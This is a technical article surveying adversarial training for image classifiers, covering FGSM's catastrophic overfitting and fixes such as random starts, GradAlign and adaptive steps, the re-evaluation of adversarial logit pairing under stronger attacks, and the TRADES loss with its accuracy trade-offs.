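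Suppose a network's loss on an image is 0.05, and brightening one pixel by eight levels raises it to 2.0. But the loss dips slightly just above the pixel's original value, so the gradient points towards darkening the pixel. FGSM therefore darkens it by eight levels, where the loss is again 0.05. The single-step loss is 0.05, while the min-max loss is at least 2.0.

Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of curvature in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin's team had trained. They compared the loss after one attack step with the loss after an iterative attack. The ratio was 19% for an ordinary network and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, but they had not vanished. Their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. Training had also made the attack itself worse, since images made for this network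 were weaker against other networks. An Inception v4 network misclassified 39.2% of the images made for ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made for the adversarially trained version.

To get past the curvature, Tramèr and colleagues used half of ε for a step in a random direction and the other half for a gradient step. The table shows error rates at ε = 16/256, with every gradient step aimed at the least likely class.

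| Attack | Ordinary network | Single-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, made for Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An attack on the adversarially trained network did more damage when its first step was random than when that step followed the gradient. An attack crafted on another network also did more damage than one crafted on the network itself, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. The network therefore lacked the hoped-for robustness to attackers without access to it.

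### Borrowing attacks from other networks

A network can weaken FGSM because its own weights determine the perturbation. Ensemble adversarial training partly prevents this by using attacks on the network being trained in some batches and attacks generated from pretrained networks in others. The pretrained networks' weights are fixed, so the new network can't learn to weaken the attacks generated from them.

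For an Inception ResNet v2 network, this lowered the worst error under attacks transferred from networks not used in its training from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the clean error rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. The network ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences. But multi-step attacks that used the network's own gradients worked about as well as before. The method protects against attackers who lack the network's weights, while the min-max cost also aims to protect against those who have them.

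### Random starts

Tramèr and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on their random-step attack. It scored over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against PGD-20, which suggested that single-step training could not make networks robust to multi-step attacks.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived single-step training with a different random start. In effect, they took one PGD step of size α from a random point anywhere in the ball. They trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points.

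| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues said their method was as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry's network had reached under a weaker test. But in the table, where all the runs used the same modern speed-ups, such as half-precision arithmetic, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust. The robustness of the fast networks was real, at least on a small scale. For a small MNIST network trained with the fast method, an exact solver proved that 96.8% of test digits had no adversarial example at ε = 0.1, against 96.7% after PGD training.

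Wong and colleagues called the failures in the table catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero even on the training images. Learning-rate schedules and longer training could also cause it. They could avoid the collapse in a network trained without random starts by testing a few training images with PGD and stopping early, but that network had only 38.86% robust accuracy and 71.14% clean accuracy.

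On CIFAR-10, random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70, according to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). One proposed reason is that they help a network recover after it has started to fail. In an experiment in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a few batches of PGD training after each of several collapses also kept plain FGSM training robust.

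### Shorter steps and aligned gradients

Wong and colleagues thought random starts worked by training the network on perturbations from the whole ball, not just from its corners, where every pixel changes by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by running PGD training and moving every finished perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so robustness did not depend on including perturbations from the rest of the ball.

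They argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over a shorter distance. With α = 10/255, a pixel that starts at −5 and steps upwards ends at +5, short of the limit of 8, and the typical change per pixel is about seven levels. When both used early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts. The explanation also fits the failure at α = 16/255, since a step that long carries every pixel to the edge of the ball wherever it starts.

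Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse by measuring the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In plain FGSM training, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%.

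The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies faint noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters, so they added a general penalty, GradAlign, to the FGSM cost:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

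Here η is a random point in the ball. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so a network cannot lower it by making them smaller. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, whereas random starts alone failed at 10/255. It also prevented the collapse of two-step PGD training at large ε. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because the optimiser has to differentiate a penalty that already contains gradients.

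### A bound in place of cross-entropy

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and changed the loss that the optimiser minimises. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature is at most one half. If z are the logits on the clean image and z′ those on the attacked one, the loss after the attack can't exceed

$$L_{\text{QUB}}=L(z)+(z'-z)^{\top}\nabla_z L(z)+\tfrac14\lVert z'-z\rVert_2^2$$

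Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and an attack changes the logits from (2, 0) to (0.5, 1). The bound's three terms are 0.13, 0.30 and 0.81, which sum to 1.24, while the actual cross-entropy is 0.97. The bound also penalizes harmless changes. If the logits move to (4, 0) instead, the network assigns more probability to the correct class and its cross-entropy falls to 0.02, but the bound is 0.89.

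On CIFAR-10, You and Lee combined this loss with several training attacks. N-FGSM, one of the methods in the table, uses a larger random start and does not clip the perturbation to the ε-ball.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, before → after | AutoAttack accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% → 71.13% | 43.34% → 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% → 80.76% | 45.17% → 47.00% |
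| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.93% → 79.75% | 45.75% → 47.33% |
| PGD with ten steps | 81.53% → 80.24% | 48.33% → 49.91% |

PGD gained about as much as the fast methods, so the new loss does not specifically repair single-step training. It limits the loss value only at the perturbation the attack found, and a worse one may exist elsewhere in the ball. You and Lee attribute the poor result with random starts to misleading perturbations, and the new loss then smooths the network around them.

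### Letting the network set the step size

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) focused on the attack in *SORA*. They used FGSM steps of many sizes to test a network that had collapsed during training at a fixed ε. Accuracy was high at some sizes and dropped sharply at others, such as 2/255, a pattern they call epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar ten years earlier, when they started drawing ε at random.

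Their method estimates how straight the loss surface is and shortens the step when it bends. Let g be the gradient at the random starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient at the finished adversarial example. Backpropagation already computes nearly all of g′ during the weight update, so the estimate costs almost nothing. The step size for the next batch is

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big),\qquad v=\text{running average of }\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

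The attack uses the maximum step when v = 1, which happens when the loss is linear. With the paper's settings of $\alpha_0=0.02$ and $\alpha_{\max}=16/255$, the step is about ten brightness levels when v = 0.5 and five when v = 0. Each pixel then gets its own random step between zero and α*.

The results depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the maximum step almost throughout, so the adaptation hardly mattered. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54%, against 1.90% for N-FGSM. Removing the adaptive step lowered its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 17.23%. Teymourian and colleagues ran the rival methods with their best published settings, which suited other datasets. They also searched for better settings but found none that worked well both on PathMNIST and elsewhere.

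The cosine between g and g′ is also an early sign of collapse. In one CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM training, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM attacks visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD attacks.

### A collapse that barely changes the training loss

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with an exponential running average that favors recent weights. Between two of these checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The PGD-10 accuracy of the averaged weights stayed at 44–46%.

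Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. Pan therefore thinks the loss does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

The 7.5% figure may understate the change in the loss. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class well under 100% probability. This raises the lowest possible loss from 0 to roughly 1.5, so 7.5% of the total is a larger share of the part that training can reduce. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured also suggests that a collapse can lower the single-step loss noticeably. Whether the change is small or large, minimising the single-step loss does not push the network back to its state before the collapse.

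Pan counters collapse by resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, while in collapsing runs it fell by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset an epoch later and led to a final accuracy of 7.94%.

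With this safeguard, Pan reached an average of 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The best earlier fast method in the comparison scored 50.10%, and PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.49% in about twice the time. The underlying cost, however, is not plain FGSM training:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\lVert Z_c-Z_a\rVert_*+m\,\lVert z_c-z_a\rVert_2^2$$

The cross-entropy applies only to the clean logits $z_c$. The other two terms penalise differences between clean and attacked logits, for each image and for the whole batch of B images, with weights m and γ that grow during training. The nuclear norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Without resets, two of four runs collapsed and the other two averaged 50.67%, so the high score comes from this loss and the resets only guard against failure. The evidence that they do so is thin, because three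 of the four runs with resets enabled never triggered one. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

### Loss, attack or optimisation

Cross-entropy probably does not cause the collapse. PGD training minimises the same loss and does not collapse at ε = 8/255, even when all its perturbations lie in the corners of the ball, as FGSM's do. The random-start result from You and Lee also suggests this, since a stricter loss made matters worse when the perturbations were poor.

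The optimiser affects when a collapse happens and whether a given run escapes it. But Pan's resets did not save plain FGSM training, because its running average eventually drifted into the collapsed region too. Each weight update treats the FGSM perturbation as fixed, so it does not directly optimise the weights to make the attack fail. The loss surface seems to bend as a side effect. FGSM then no longer finds the points where the loss is high, and training stops correcting them.

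The collapse therefore comes mainly from the attack, which uses a step that is too long for the curvature of the loss. Shorter steps, more steps and a penalty on curvature all help, but a second gradient step does not prevent collapse if ε is large enough. When ε is small, plain FGSM training may be enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with it on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 or 4/255.

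## Adversarial logit pairing: a penalty that misled its evaluation

In early 2018, no published ImageNet network could resist multi-step attacks. Single-step training had failed against them, and Mądry and colleagues had tried PGD training only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) applied PGD training to ImageNet and added a penalty that seemed to raise robust accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%. Four months later, other researchers reduced the robust accuracy of one of the networks released with the method to 0.6%, mainly by running the same kind of attack for longer.

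### The cost

Kannan and colleagues got better results when they did not solve Mądry's min-max problem literally. They went back to Goodfellow's mixture of clean and attacked images but used PGD in place of FGSM to produce the attacked image $\tilde x$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\big]$$

They called this mixed-minibatch PGD. The clean half helps to keep accuracy on unaltered images high. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty on the distance between the logits z of each clean image and those of its attacked version, averaged over a batch of m images:

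$$J_{\text{ALP}}(\theta)=J(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and an attack changes the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 0). The network classifies both inputs correctly, with cross-entropy losses of 0.07 and 0.35. The squared distance between the logits is 2, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 1.0 to the loss.

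Kannan and colleagues argued for the penalty on the grounds that adversarial training leaves out some information. It alters a picture of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog, then trains the network to classify the altered picture as a cat. Nothing in the cost indicates that the altered picture resembles the original more than it resembles pictures of other cats. Pairing the logits supplies this information, and they hoped it would lead the network to use meaningful features, such as the position of the ears. They also tried penalising differences between the output probabilities, but this worked less well on MNIST.

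### Penalties that need no attack

To find out how much the penalty alone contributed, Kannan and colleagues also paired random clean images, usually from different classes. They meant this variant, clean logit pairing, as a control, but to their surprise it produced high robust accuracy. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly and called this logit squeezing. Neither variant needs an attack during training, so both take little more computation than ordinary training. Both were trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from nearly zero to about 25%.

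The table gives the accuracies they reported. The transfer attacks used images made for other networks.

| Dataset | Training | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixed-minibatch PGD | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial logit pairing | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4% | 96.8% |
| SVHN | Mixed-minibatch PGD | 44.4% | 55.4% |
| SVHN | Adversarial logit pairing | 46.9% | 56.2% |
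| SVHN | Clean logit pairing | 39.1% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Mixed-minibatch PGD | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 46.7% |

The ImageNet rows are for an Inception v3 network, which took about six days to train on 53 GPUs. Its clean accuracy with logit pairing was 72%. The attacker knew the weights and could change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Every attack targeted a random class or the least likely one, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by getting one breed of dog classified as a similar breed. Kannan and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy across a set of attacks, each with at most ten steps of at most 2/255.

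Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 20 brightness levels, too few to cross the allowed range of 32. Still, the table shows no sign of gradient masking, since white-box attacks were more effective than transferred ones in every row.

There were still reasons to doubt that logit pairing made networks robust. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to unrelated images, such as a cat and a lorry, and it is hard to see why this would make either harder to attack. A network can also lower all three penalties without becoming more robust. For example, dividing every logit by ten divides the squared distances by a hundred but changes no predictions, even on attacked images. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop attacks against their method.

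### A longer attack on the released network

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) began with the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had published. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, with the same limit of 16/255 and random target classes. The network classified 0.6% of the attacked images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the target class. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

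Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images, along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction, to see why short attacks had failed. Around some images, the paired network's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and the loss was lower close to the image. PGD could still maximize the loss on this surface, but it needed more steps. At the full perturbation limit of 16/255, both networks had roughly zero accuracy.

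They also pointed out that the cost differs from Mądry's in two ways. It adds the loss on clean images, and its inner step lowers the loss for some wrong class instead of raising the loss for the right one, because Kannan and colleagues trained on targeted attacks. A network that resists only targeted attacks is less robust than one that resists any attack.

Engstrom and colleagues report that Kannan and colleagues, in private correspondence, acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models, which they were still investigating. The objection has some force because, according to the code page *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the attacked network was a ResNet-v2-50 for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, not the Inception v3 network behind the 27.9%. The attack did not test that figure directly, but the same code and a similarly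 short attack had made the released network look robust too.

### Which variants kept some robustness

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) reported that the released network had also been trained with the classification loss on clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended mixed batches. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained all the variants themselves. They searched for the attack's most damaging step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points, counting an image as robust only if every run failed.

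On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from one starting point, and the strongest took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10, the default attack took 10 steps of 2/255 from one starting point, and the strongest took 400 steps of 4/255 from each of 100 starting points. The table shows accuracy under the default attack, then under the strongest.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 |
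|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% |
| Clean images, with adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% |
| Mixed batches | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% |
| Mixed batches, with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% |
| Attacked images only | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% |
| Attacked images only, with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% |

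Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave almost no real protection. Plots of the loss around MNIST digits showed many local maxima, where PGD can get stuck. For some digits, only a few of the 10,000 PGD runs reached a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake. More and larger steps from a single starting point cut the logit-squeezed MNIST network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and the extra starting points accounted for the rest of the drop.

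Adversarial logit pairing did better. With mixed batches, it kept 1.7 points more accuracy on MNIST and 3.2 points more on CIFAR-10 than training without the penalty. When training used only attacked images, pairing seemed to add 1.4 points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10 under the default attack, but it lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 0.3 points under the strongest. All these figures come from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains came from real robustness or from more distortion of the loss surface.

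A distorted loss surface does not prove that a network is weak. In the MNIST network trained on clean images with adversarial logit pairing, the loss had a local maximum at the original image, which hinders attacks that start there. The network still kept 88.9% accuracy when attacked from 10,000 random starts.

Mosbach and colleagues also tested Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The accuracy of a network that Kannan and colleagues had released for it fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under the strongest targeted attack. With the original recipe of mixed batches and attacks aimed at the least likely class, pairing raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%. Training on untargeted attacks instead, without any penalty, gave 17.9%. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' objection to targeted training, although switching to untargeted attacks lowered robust accuracy from 16.3%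 to 12.5% when training used only attacked images. Combining untargeted attacks, mixed batches and pairing gave the best robust accuracy, 20.1%, but pairing lowered clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%.

### A weak baseline

The penalty's apparent gain on ImageNet also depended on a low baseline, the 3.9% accuracy that PGD training reached without it. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet with PGD and no pairing term. It kept 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step targeted attack at 16/255, whereas Kannan and colleagues had reported 30.2% for a ResNet-101 with logit pairing. A larger ResNet-152, also trained without pairing, scored 52.5%, and 39.2% when Xie and colleagues extended the attack to 2,000 steps.

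The two groups' training differed in many respects, so the result from Xie and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the penalty. For example, they used 30 attack steps and much larger batches, and trained only on attacked images. But their result does show that PGD training could work on ImageNet without logit pairing, and that 3.9% was a poor estimate of what PGD training could achieve. The greater robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 62.3% for the ResNet-152.

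### How a training cost can weaken its own test

The pairing term is small whenever the training attack fails to move the logits much. That can happen because no allowed perturbation moves them much, or because PGD stops before it finds one that does. Training lowers the loss either way, as with FGSM. This explanation doesn't apply to clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which use no attack in training. Those penalties act only on the training images and their noisy copies, so the network can still behave quite differently elsewhere in the ball.

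Using the same attack on two networks is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. On MNIST, the strongest attack by Mosbach and colleagues lowered accuracy by 7 points for the network trained only on attacked images and by 66 points for the logit-squeezed network. A researcher using a fixed, short attack would have attributed most of that difference to the training loss.

Attacks that don't use the network's gradients don't always reveal the problem either. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. It reduced the logit-squeezed MNIST network's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under default PGD, but the true accuracy was at most 5.0%. SPSA also reduced accuracy more than default PGD did on the adversarially trained networks, so comparing the two attacks would not have been enough to single out logit squeezing.

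Goodfellow and Kurakin helped Carlini and colleagues write the 2019 evaluation guidelines, and these cite both re-evaluations of logit pairing. The guidelines advise testers to double the number of attack steps and check that this does not make the attack more effective, to start from at least ten random points, and to change the attack's loss where the defence requires it. They also advise researchers to release the exact model they evaluated, because comparisons are much less useful when the released model is different. Doubling the steps would probably have revealed the weakness of the released ImageNet network. Ten starting points might not have been enough for logit squeezing on MNIST, where Mosbach and colleagues used 10,000.

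More steps and restarts were enough to break logit pairing, but breaking some networks also requires a different attack loss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a ResNet-20 on which every multi-step attack that used cross-entropy ran into gradient masking. The network kept 16% accuracy against one of these attacks even when the attack could set each pixel to any value.

The same fault can appear in TRADES, a loss that researchers still use widely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Like adversarial logit pairing, it penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, but its attack maximises that difference directly. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used it to train CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in random seed. One scored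 28.7% under PGD-10 but 10.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 24.4% and 20.3%, so the network that did better under PGD-10 did worse under AutoAttack.

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) also penalises logits, but without adversarial training. Before the penalty was added, its defence resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Penalising the spread of each image's logits raised that accuracy close to the 42.27% of a TRADES network. Rescaling the logits does not change the DLR loss, so smaller logits alone cannot explain the improvement. But logit squeezing on MNIST also kept 39.0% accuracy under a strengthened attack, until Mosbach and colleagues added thousands of random starts.

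## TRADES and MART: separating accuracy from stability

A classifier can fail under attack because it already misclassifies the clean image, or because a small change to the pixels flips a correct answer. Mądry's formulation doesn't distinguish between these failures because it measures only the highest loss among the allowed perturbations. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to penalise the two failures separately, with an adjustable weight that sets how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. MART, published in 2020, penalises instability most on images that the network already gets wrong.

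### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues start by splitting the robust error of a classifier f into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the error rate on clean inputs. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an allowed change can flip the prediction. The best-known TRADES network for CIFAR-10 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, so its natural error was 15.08% and its boundary error was at least 28.31%.

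Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional input x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into stripes of width ε, and the correct label alternates from one stripe to the next.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

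The first classifier classifies every clean input correctly, but every point is within ε of the next stripe, so an attacker can always change its answer. The second ignores the input, so no attack can change its answer, but it is wrong half the time.

The example is artificial because the correct label changes when the attacker moves a point into the next stripe, but robust error still counts the old label as correct. When an attack on a photograph is limited to eight brightness levels, a person would normally see the same object before and after.

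### The upper bound behind TRADES

Both parts of the robust error are 0-1 losses, so training needs smooth substitutes. For two classes with labels 1 and −1, let the sign of the score f(x) be the prediction and let φ be a surrogate loss. Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal R^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal R_\phi(f)-\mathcal R_\phi^*\big)+\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

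Here $\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)$ is the robust error of $f$, and $\mathcal R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach. $\mathcal R_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and $\mathcal R_\phi^*$ is its minimum. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess natural error.

The average of the last term is never below the boundary error. If an attacker can change the prediction, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs at the worst point, so their product is negative and the loss is at least 1. If the attacker can't, the loss is still at least 0.

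The bound holds for every data distribution and every positive λ, provided the loss is never negative, is at least 1 when the score is zero, and is calibrated, which roughly means that minimising it favours the more likely label. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms meets these conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no bound of this form can be tighter for all distributions and classifiers at once, but the bound can still be loose on a particular dataset. They tested it on a network that separates MNIST 1s from 3s. The two sides differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which they took as confirmation that the bound was tight. But the left side was only about 0.6 to 0.7%, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it limits.

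The training loss also departs from the theorem. It omits $\psi^{-1}$ and uses λ to balance accuracy against stability, and Zhang and colleagues describe its extension to more than two classes as a heuristic.

### The cost and its attack

For several classes, TRADES minimises

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

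The first term compares the clean output with the label. The second compares the clean output with the attacked one and doesn't use the label. Zhang and colleagues describe L as cross-entropy in both places, but the form in common use, which Li and colleagues give, measures the second difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p')=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

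The KL divergence between the clean and adversarial outputs is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Cross-entropy adds the entropy of the clean output, which measures how uncertain the network is. The attacker cannot change the clean output, so both losses lead to the same attack. In the weight update, however, cross-entropy also rewards confidence on clean images.

If the first of three classes is correct and an attack changes the probabilities from (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the clean loss is 0.22 and the KL divergence is 0.19. With a weight 1/λ of 6, the TRADES loss is 1.39, while Mądry's loss at the same point is 0.69. If the network instead gave (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) both before and after the attack, the KL penalty would be zero, and the TRADES loss would be just the clean loss of 1.61 for the misclassification.

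The penalty needs no label, so researchers can also compute it on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues pointed this out, and other groups soon applied the penalty to hundreds of thousands of extra images.

PGD cannot start this attack from the clean image. The divergence between an output and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero and the attack would never move. TRADES therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it then takes ten steps of 0.007 within a limit of 0.031, just under 8/255.

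Takeru Miyato and colleagues had penalised the same kind of difference in 2015. They called their method virtual adversarial training because it uses the network's own prediction in place of the true label. They faced the same zero gradient, so they started from a random direction and estimated the one in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply. They mainly wanted to improve accuracy when few images have labels. TRADES turned the idea into a defence by adding a multi-step attack and a bound on robust error.

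### What stability costs in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights on the penalty.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight helps most when it is small. Going from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about four, while going from 1 to 5 adds only six more points and lowers clean accuracy by about another five. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the same range of weights raises robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

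With a wide residual network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only to 56.43%. With a weight of 1, the scores were 88.64% and 49.14%, both higher than the 87.30% and 47.04% of Mądry's network. However, Rice and colleagues later found that PGD training does at least as well as TRADES when both stop early, so these figures overstate the contribution of the loss.

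A version of TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, and attackers saw only the predicted labels. On average, they needed 11.41% larger perturbations to fool the winning network than the runner-up. The result is useful evidence because other teams designed the attacks, although winning entries usually depend on more than their loss function.

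### Runs that only look robust

Li and colleagues checked TRADES for gradient masking because it resembles logit pairing. They called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The table shows how many of their runs were unstable with a batch size of 256.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
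| 1 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Smaller batches and higher learning rates increased the instability. On CIFAR-100 with a weight of 3, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 and none with batches of 512. Instability is rare at the usual weight of 6 and common at the low weights someone might choose to keep clean accuracy high. In three CIFAR-100 runs with a weight of 1 and a decaying learning rate, average accuracy was 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

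In one unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones, as it had in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found. When the instability began, the gradient of the KL term spiked, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the training attack. The attack pushes the clean and attacked outputs apart, the weight update pulls them together, and the network settles where gradient attacks cannot easily separate them.

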